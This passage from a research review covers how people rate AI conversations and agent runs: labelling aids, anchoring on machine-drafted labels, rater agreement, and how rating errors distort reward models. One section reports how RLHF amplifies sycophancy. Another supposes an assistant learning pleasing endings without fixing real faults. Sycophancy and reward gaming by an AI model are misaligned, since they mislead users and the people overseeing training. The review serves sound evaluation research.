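The table lists six aids, starting with the one that leaves the rater the most to decide.

| Aid | What it saves the rater | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Search and navigation | Scrolling to find an earlier turn | The rater searches for the wrong word and finds nothing |
| Links between repeated keywords | Thinking of a word to search for | Passages without a link look unrelated |
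| Summary | Reading and remembering the earlier turns | It omits or distorts the detail that matters |
| Passages marked by software | Scanning for possible faults | The rater skims everything else |
| Proposed label | Coming up with an answer | The rater adopts a plausible wrong answer |
| Finished draft | Finding the answer, the evidence and the reasons | The rater checks only that the draft makes sense |

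In the trip-planning conversation, a search for "stairs" finds turn 1, but only a rater who already has doubts about the church tower would search for it. A summary could accurately describe the user as visiting a hilly city with an elderly father, but leave out the stairs. A machine-drafted label could pass the conversation because the plans in turns 2 and 4 avoid stairs. A rater who checks only those two turns will find that the evidence is accurate and approve the wrong verdict.

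Developers have built tools with the simpler aids but rarely test whether they improve labels. *EduCoder* (Ashraf, Malamut and colleagues, 2025) describes software for classroom transcripts with keyword search, a speaker filter and navigation by lesson segment. Eighteen educators tried it, and 12 answered a survey on topics such as adoption and privacy. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that keeps an AI agent's task and final answer in view while the annotator scrolls through its steps. The paper reports how often two language models agreed when labelling with the tool, but gives no results for people.

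### Linked keywords and a locked panel

The raters in *CIG* judged how much each message added to a debate or community discussion. A left panel showed a GPT-5 summary and recent messages instead of the full history, and the messages to rate appeared one at a time on the right. Software highlighted words that appeared in both the summary and the current message, and clicking a highlighted word scrolled the left panel to where it appeared. This helped raters check whether a speaker was repeating an earlier point.

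The rating panel also stayed locked for the first 60 seconds of each new segment. The summaries had a target length of about 250 words, which takes about a minute to read at 240 words a minute. The lock stops raters from answering immediately but doesn't ensure that they read the summary.

The links lead to the summary instead of the original discussion, so they can't help a rater discover that the summary is wrong. They also depend on repeated words. If "stairs" appears in turn 1 of the trip and "staircase" in turn 6, software that matches exact words won't connect them.

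The paper doesn't compare this screen with a plain one. It compares several kinds of summary, but with GPT-5 as the rater. On one session of 198 messages, GPT-5's agreement with one researcher's ratings of overall information gain had a kappa of 0.56 without a summary, 0.69 with the kind of summary the project chose, and 0.72 with the full transcript. Human raters might benefit more or less than GPT-5 did. The researchers also favoured segments for which the summary had improved GPT-5's ratings, so the material was better suited to summaries than a random sample.

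As Siro and colleagues found when they replaced the history with summaries, a shorter text doesn't necessarily make raters agree more.

### Marking passages before choosing

Raters can also highlight passages themselves. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared pairs of long replies, each based on a source document. They highlighted passages they liked in green and passages they disliked in red, and for each passage they ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy". They then chose the better reply and briefly explained why. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per reply.

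The paper compared this procedure with a plain choice only on speed. It took 455 seconds per pair instead of 419, or 9% longer. The small difference makes sense, because annotators have to read both replies carefully either way. On 100 items that all four annotators labeled, kappa for choices made with marking was 0.47, but the paper gives no kappa for choices made without it, so we can't tell whether marking made the choices more reliable.

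Agreement on exactly which passages to mark was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators didn't have to mark every good or bad passage, so one who left a passage unmarked might still have agreed with someone else's mark on it. That is reasonable, but it also means an unmarked passage can't be counted as approved.

When software does the marking, it saves more time but also influences where people look. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), software marked likely errors in translations before annotators corrected the marks and gave a score. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. The researchers report that quality stayed the same and that there was little sign of annotators trusting the marks too much. However, the software was designed to catch as many errors as possible, and extra marks lower the time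 per mark even if people spend just as long on each translation.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tested how much translation raters trusted the error marks they were given to review by planting false ones among them. Raters usually deleted or changed the false marks, but they kept them more often than the researchers expected, and one rater kept 78.8%. Like the foils in *DialFork*, planted marks can show which raters are approving whatever they see.

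### Three proposals for every failed run

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, gave annotators machine-made labels for a much harder task, finding the earliest step responsible for an AI agent's failure. They used customer service runs from τ²-Bench and programming runs from SWE-Bench Pro. For each run, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each proposed a step, based on the full run, the correct task specification and details of the failure, such as which software tests had failed. Three annotators from a trained pool of 20 then saw the same material and the three proposals, and each chose a step and wrote a short explanation. A label became final if at least two annotators agreed.

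One of the airline runs shows how a proposal could help or mislead an annotator. A customer wants to upgrade to business class for at most $200. In step 25 the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same cabin for every flight in a booking. About 20 steps of failed payments follow. An annotator who reads only the end might blame the payments, while a proposal pointing to step 25 would lead them to the policy violation. But a proposal pointing to step 13, where the agent leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its sums, would also look plausible, even though that mistake didn't cause the failure.

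| | Customer service | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the benchmark | 400 | 86 |
| Average steps per run | 29.3 | 119.7 |
| Kappa for the chosen step | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Pairs of annotators choosing the same step | 91.2% | 66.7% |
| Final label matches Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 48.8% |
| Final label matches Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 31.4% |
| Final label matches GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 55.8% |

(The paper also gives the programming kappa as 0.674. Kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so one of those two figures must be slightly off.)

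Agreement was lower on the programming runs, which are four times as long but also require annotators to understand code. The gap is larger than the table suggests because the researchers dropped 24 of the 110 programming runs, in which no two annotators had chosen the same step. If we count those as disagreements, pairs of annotators chose the same step in about 52% of cases instead of 66.7%. The published figures also imply that all three annotators agreed on only about 43 of the 110 runs.

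Qi and colleagues include the match rates to address anchoring, the pull of a suggested answer on a rater's own answer. They point out that the rates vary a lot and that no model consistently determined the final labels. The rates do rule out the crudest form of anchoring, in which annotators copy the same model every time.

They can't show how often a proposal changed someone's mind. Let a be the share of runs on which the annotators would have chosen the model's step anyway, and c the share of the remaining runs on which they switched to it after seeing the proposal. If nobody switched away from a step they would otherwise have chosen, then

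Match rate = a + (1 − a)c

Gemini's 76.8% agreement rate doesn't show whether it influenced the annotators. They might have agreed with it on 76.8% of runs without any influence, or they might have agreed on 60% and switched to match it on 42% of the rest.

Annotators could also have followed whichever model's proposal looked best in each case. The table treats each model separately, so every final label could still have been one of the three proposals. It would help to know how often annotators chose a step that no model had proposed, and how often they rejected a step that all three had proposed.

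The paper's main results don't show how much the models' earlier proposals influenced the final labels. When the same models had only the run and the fact that it failed, they matched those labels much less often. GPT-5.4, for example, matched 10.5% of the programming labels instead of 55.8%. But the earlier proposals drew on the failure details, so the gap probably reflects their greater accuracy as well as any influence on the labels.

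Researchers could separate them by hiding the models' proposals from annotators for a random half of the runs and checking how often the annotators still chose the proposed steps. With 200 customer service runs in each half, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in Gemini's match rate from 77% to about 64%.

### Two people, one draft

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps. They judged that labelling the runs entirely by hand would cost too much, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels and cite evidence for them. Two people then independently reviewed each complete run, checked the evidence and decided on every label. On the failed runs, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label.

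These figures look far better than those from *LongRCA Bench*, where two students chose the same step in only 40% of pairs. Part of the difference may come from drafts that cite the right evidence and so lead both reviewers to the right answer. But both reviewers started from the same draft, so they could also agree by leaving the same mistake uncorrected.

Suppose each reviewer approves the draft without really checking it on a share q of runs, and otherwise judges independently. Two independent reviewers agree with probability A, and an independent reviewer agrees with the draft with probability m. Then

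Agreement = q² + 2q(1 − q)m + (1 − q)²A

If A and m are both 0.4 and reviewers never approve a draft without checking it, they agree 40% of the time. If each reviewer approves without checking on 80% of runs, they agree 78% of the time. With dozens of steps to choose from, kappa would be almost as high. The draft's accuracy affects agreement only through m. Zhao and colleagues told their reviewers to check everything, so those reviewers may have checked far more often than in this example, but we can't confirm that from the kappas.

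*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* offers a parallel from language models, though not evidence about people. When two models labelled failures from the transcripts, their agreement (kappa) was 0.62. It rose to 0.84 when both instead read the same short report of signals in the conversation, such as the user expressing frustration, and fell to 0.77 when they read the transcript as well as the report. The shared report may have helped the models notice the same real failures, or it may just have removed details they would have interpreted differently.

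Comparing people who worked from different drafts is a better test of whether reviewing helps. *MQM Re-Annotation* measured agreement between groups with no members in common, so no rater's earlier marks could raise the agreement by appearing on both sides. Agreement still improved after people reviewed one another's marks.

### When the machine is right and when it is wrong

To find out whether an aid helps, researchers need the correct answers and separate results for good and bad advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested fact-checking aids this way. Ten separate groups of about 72 people each judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The table covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, of which it judged 60.5%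 correctly.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

Showing the verdict helped raters most on sentences where it was right, but made them less accurate where it was wrong. Showing only the evidence helped less where the verdict was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. It was the only aid that significantly improved overall accuracy. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt.

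Whether an aid pays off depends on how often it is right. If it is right on a share a of cases, raises accuracy by g on those and lowers it by h on the others, the overall change is

Change = a·g − (1 − a)·h

Here the AI's verdict raised people's accuracy by 14.7 points when it was right. Since the AI was right on 60.5% of sentences, a loss of 22.5 points on the rest would cancel that gain. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same gain and loss would raise overall accuracy by almost 13 points. But a project with a model that accurate might use people mainly to catch the remaining 5%, and showing the verdict lowers their accuracy on those cases.

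The benefit also changed with practice. In a later round, the raters' unaided accuracy was higher, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the full output, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. A project that tests an aid on new raters should therefore test it again once they have experience.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker kind of suggestion, in which people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with brief explanations. The questions included some about long texts and some about whether an AI was being deceptive. On 122 questions that the model was unsure about, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

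Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. The figures alone only weakly support that, because accuracy didn't fall when the model was wrong, and a wrong answer would be less useful even to a careful reader. Their observations of individual answers are more convincing. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, some used the suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking them.

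The study also had a model split each question into smaller ones. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve deception detection. For a conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A model-written summary or checklist could likewise cover a conversation's topic but leave out what raters are reviewing it for.

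*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. People checked whether court cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. Without help, they did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. When they saw its recommendations, they caught most of its mistakes, and good advice helped them more than following bad advice hurt them.

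None of these tests asked people to judge a whole conversation between a user and an assistant. Still, the fact-checking results suggest that software that puts statements that may conflict side by side should leave the verdict to the rater.

### Suggestions without a right answer

Suggested labels can change people's answers even on matters of opinion, where no one can check whether a suggestion was right. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label short excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw a language model's labels, either as text or already highlighted on the form. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, although an extra question about the suggestions may have added some time. People's labels also moved towards the model's, so the model scored better when the researchers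 evaluated it against those labels. A project checking an automatic judge against people should therefore not show them the judge's answers first.

The design of the form can make people more likely to accept a suggestion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. If approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it requires a paragraph, raters will probably approve too many. Asking for a short explanation in both cases, as Qi and colleagues did, makes the effort more equal.

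### Showing the draft later

Delaying advice can also limit anchoring. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. *EduCoder* lets a project show a model's notes during labelling, only afterwards, or not at all. *Annotrace* records whether each answer came from a person or a model.

A project could have raters submit an answer, show them the machine-drafted label, let them revise, and save both answers. The first answers measure agreement without the draft's influence. On transcripts with known faults, the revisions show how often raters correct a mistake after seeing the draft and how often they change a right answer to a wrong one. This saves no reading time, because raters judge the whole transcript before they get any help, so it makes sense to do it for a random sample and show raters the draft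 from the start on the rest.

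## What do rating errors do to reward models and model comparisons?

Saving raters' first answers keeps a machine's mistakes out of the labels, but raters also make mistakes. How much these mistakes damage a reward model or a ranking depends on how many there are and whether different raters make the same ones.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Some rating errors are random, such as when a rater misclicks, gets distracted during turn 6, or is in a generous mood. These errors point in different directions, so they partly cancel when a project averages several ratings. Other errors are shared. If most raters fail to connect the church tower with the stairs, most of them will score the trip-planning conversation too high, and adding ten more raters won't correct the average.

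Suppose all raters share an error of b points, and their individual errors are independent with variance v. The average of k ratings then has an expected squared error of

b² + v/k

On a five-point scale with b = 0.5 and v = 1, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 1.1 points for one rater, 0.67 for five and 0.51 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.5. The Spearman-Brown formula covers only the part of the error that shrinks as raters are added (v/k), so by that formula, the hundred-person average would look almost perfectly reliable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model of strained raters has the same limit.

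### From agreement to accuracy

When raters choose between two conversations, their agreement can reveal how often they are right, but only under strict assumptions. Suppose one conversation really is better, each rater picks it with probability p in every pair, and their errors are independent. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

which gives

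p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The raters who compared booking conversations for Shoaeinaeini and colleagues agreed on 65% of pairs when both picked a winner. That makes the probability that a rater is right p = (1 + √0.30) / 2, or about 0.77. A majority of three is right when at least two raters are, which has a probability of p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 87%.

| Agreement between two raters | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
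|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | 73% | 78% |
| 65% | 77% | 87% | 92% |
| 75% | 85% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | over 99% |

The equation has a second solution, because raters who are right only 23% of the time would also agree on 65% of pairs. The table's figures therefore depend on the assumption that raters do better than chance.

The formula still gives the raters' average accuracy when some are better than others, if pairs of raters are chosen at random. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, estimates reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70 for the annotators of HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset.

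Differences in difficulty between the conversations matter more. Suppose half of the pairs are obvious and the other half are so close that raters effectively guess. They will agree on 75% of pairs, which corresponds in the table to 85% accuracy for one rater and 94% for a majority of three. The actual accuracy is 75% for both, because on the close pairs a majority of three guesses is still right only half the time.

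The formula also overestimates accuracy when raters share a bias. Suppose a charming last reply misleads people in a fifth of the pairs, so that each rater picks the better conversation 30% of the time in those pairs and 80% of the time in the rest. Two raters will agree on 66% of pairs, which by the formula implies that one rater is right 78% of the time and a majority of three 88%. The real figures are 70% and 76%. Adding many more raters brings the majority's accuracy only to about 80%, because a large panel will almost always be wrong about the misleading fifth.

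Sometimes there is no right answer. If 77% of people prefer a fast assistant and 23% prefer a reassuring one, two randomly chosen people will agree 65% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake. A majority vote then measures which preference is more common.

### Are inconsistent raters just noisy?

Raters who contradict themselves can lean in one direction, so their errors are not always random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They looked for similar prompts that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

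So a project's rule for excluding raters can change its labels, but this doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some close votes, so the 18.6% is stronger evidence for the rule's effect if random removal flips far fewer.

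Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases from another dataset, PRISM, in which a person had scored identical replies to the same prompt very differently. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the person probably had no preference to report. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

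### Random errors shrink the learned gap

Suppose raters' choices get reversed at random with probability e. If people would otherwise prefer A with probability P, the labels favour A with probability

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P)

If raters make no errors, a two-point lead in reward means they choose A 88% of the time. If 20% of their choices are reversed, that falls to 73%, and a reward model that fits the labels learns a lead of only one point. The model still ranks A higher as long as fewer than half of the choices are reversed.

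If raters get a fraction e of comparisons wrong, the learned gap for close pairs is about 1 − 2e times the true gap, and detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as it would with error-free ratings. If raters misjudge 10% of comparisons between short conversations and 30% of those between long ones, a developer would need four times as many comparisons of long conversations to detect an equally small difference.

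*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between assistant replies, and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. The formula predicts 25% for very close pairs and 20% for pairs two points apart, which is roughly right.

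Despite this damage, reversing 10% of the labels lowered the share of pairs that the models ranked correctly by less than one percentage point. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar robustness. Its reward model scored 84% on a standard test with the original labels, 80% when random labels replaced a quarter of them, and 72% when they replaced three quarters.

A smaller gap might not matter much if all gaps shrank equally, because a developer could compensate by training harder against the reward. But Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, which depends only on their order. The chosen replies got worse as more labels were reversed, so the order must have suffered too. With half of the labels reversed, picking by reward was no better than picking at random, even though the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.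 (Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so this shows a departure from that model's preferences rather than from people's.)

Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This is worrying because people are most likely to err on close pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the chance of an error depend on the two replies. But Wu reversed every label in the closest group, and real raters would probably get about half of them right.

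*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the original preference labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, though such estimates can include differences in taste as well as errors. If 39% of the labels really were reversed at random, the gaps between close pairs would already have shrunk to about a fifth of their true size before Wu changed any labels.

HH-RLHF contains multi-turn dialogues, but Li and colleagues criticize it, among other datasets, because the two versions of each dialogue usually differ only in the last turn. No published experiment seems to have varied label noise or the number of raters while training a reward model on preferences between whole conversations.

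### How a shared habit can become a behaviour

Random errors mostly weaken what a reward model learns, but a shared habit teaches it something false. The best evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard formula for the ideal result of training:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

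Here r is the reward and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards higher reward. If raters tend to prefer agreement to correction, replies that agree with the user get a higher r, and training makes them more common.

To test this, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies got the higher average reward. When they picked the highest-scoring of several new replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. The experiment starts with finished reward models, so the claim that the bias comes from raters depends on the theory and on earlier evidence that people favour replies matching the user's beliefs.

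A habit of rewarding good endings could work the same way, but this is an inference, because no study seems to have traced such a habit from raters to a trained assistant. The evidence that transcript raters overweight endings is also mixed. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) comes closest, and points out that reward learning usually assumes people weigh all the steps of a run equally, while the peak-end rule suggests they give more weight to later and more intense ones.

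Suppose an assistant ends 20% of its conversations with a warm farewell, and raters prefer the warm version of otherwise equal conversations 62% of the time. That preference amounts to 0.5 points of reward. By the formula above, warm farewells would rise to 29% of conversations if β is 1, 65% if β is 4, and 97% if β is 10. A mild preference among raters could therefore lead the assistant to give a warm farewell almost every time. An assistant trained this way might learn to end a trip plan with an aquarium and a friendly goodbye without learning to avoid the tower.

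### Testing an automatic judge against people

Rating errors also affect how good an automatic judge appears to be. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a dataset of dialogues by professional script writers that average about 11 turns. Annotators saw a conversation up to some point, the writer's next turn, and an alternative next turn, usually from a language model. They rated how similar the two turns were in content and style, and judged whether the alternative was a reasonable continuation.

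Five people labelled each alternative. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33. The table shows how often two versions of an automatic judge matched the most common human answer.

| People who gave the most common answer | Yes-or-no judge | Five-point judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 76% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

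The judges did best where people agreed. Those items were probably easier, but the human answers were also more dependable. When only two of five people chose the most common answer, another five might well have chosen a different one, so a mismatch says little about the judge. The 37% of unanimous items that the five-point judge missed are better evidence of a real weakness. (Annotators judged one turn after about 100 words of history, so agreement on whole transcripts could be quite different.)

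Many projects have only one human label per item. If that label is right with probability p, the judge is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, they match with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p at 0.77, a perfect judge would match 77% of the labels, and a judge that is right 90% of the time would match 72%. Two people would match each other 65% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with one another, just by being more accurate than a single rater.

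Shared errors can even make a worse judge score higher than a better one. In the earlier example, a charming ending misled raters in a fifth of the pairs. A perfect judge would match 70% of their individual choices. A judge that made the same mistake in all of those pairs but was otherwise perfect would match 78%, and a larger panel of raters would widen its lead.

### More conversations, more raters or slower reading?

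Random rating errors increase the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two assistants is better. If a perfect rater would prefer the better assistant's conversation in 64% of pairs, raters who are right 77% of the time will prefer it in only 58%. Detecting the difference with 80% probability then takes about 330 comparisons instead of 100.

Suppose a project can pay for B readings and wants to estimate an assistant's average score. If k people read each conversation, the project can cover B/k conversations. Let T be the variance between conversations and E the variance from rating errors. The variance of the assistant's average is then

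(T + E/k) / (B/k) = (kT + E) / B

For a fixed total number of labels, the standard error is smallest when one person reads each conversation (k = 1). With T = 0.3 and E = 0.7, having five people read each of 200 conversations gives a standard error 48% larger than having one person read each of 1,000. Single labels are also more efficient for comparing automatic judges. Under the earlier assumptions, they require about 2.4 times as many items as a majority of five but only a fifth as many labels per item, so they need about half as many labels in total.

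The formula assumes that errors on different conversations are independent, which is not true if a few people do all the rating. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had each rated for safety. In one simulated comparison of two models with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored that the same people had rated many conversations, and 0.045 when they accounted for it. So a project should spread the work over many raters, and have the same people rate both assistants.

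Some research recommends far more raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough to tell two models apart, but nearly always with more than ten raters per item. Summarizing that work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise adding items to measure how well a model matches the majority vote, and adding raters to measure how well it matches the range of opinion. However, the simulated models in *Forest vs Tree* gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so the benefit comes partly from seeing more of each model's answers. A project that compares two assistants' average scores doesn't get that benefit.

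Extra raters are worth paying for when the verdict on each conversation matters, as in a safety review. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, reaching even moderate reliability for a single item took three or four raters.

Slower reading may be a better use of the money than either. For close comparisons, the information in one choice grows with (2p − 1)², where p is the rater's accuracy, so slower reading is worthwhile if it increases this quantity by a larger factor than it increases reading time. Raising accuracy from 77% to 90% roughly doubles the information, which would just about justify taking twice as long. Nobody seems to have measured how accuracy rises with reading time for long transcripts, but careful reading can also reduce errors that raters share, which adding raters can't do.

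Training data involves a similar choice between more labels and more accurate ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to the initial data barely improved the reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. Random errors should have mattered less as the data grew, so the unchecked pairs may have contained systematic errors or just repeated what the model had already learned. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared accurate labels at $1 each with less accurate ones at 10 cents on five question-answering tasks. It was best to buy only the less accurate labels with a budget of up to $64, a mixture with $64 to $1,024, and only accurate labels with more than that.

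A project that mostly uses one rater per conversation should still have a second person independently rate a random sample, because how often raters disagree can't be estimated from single labels. It also needs some conversations with known faults to detect errors that raters share.
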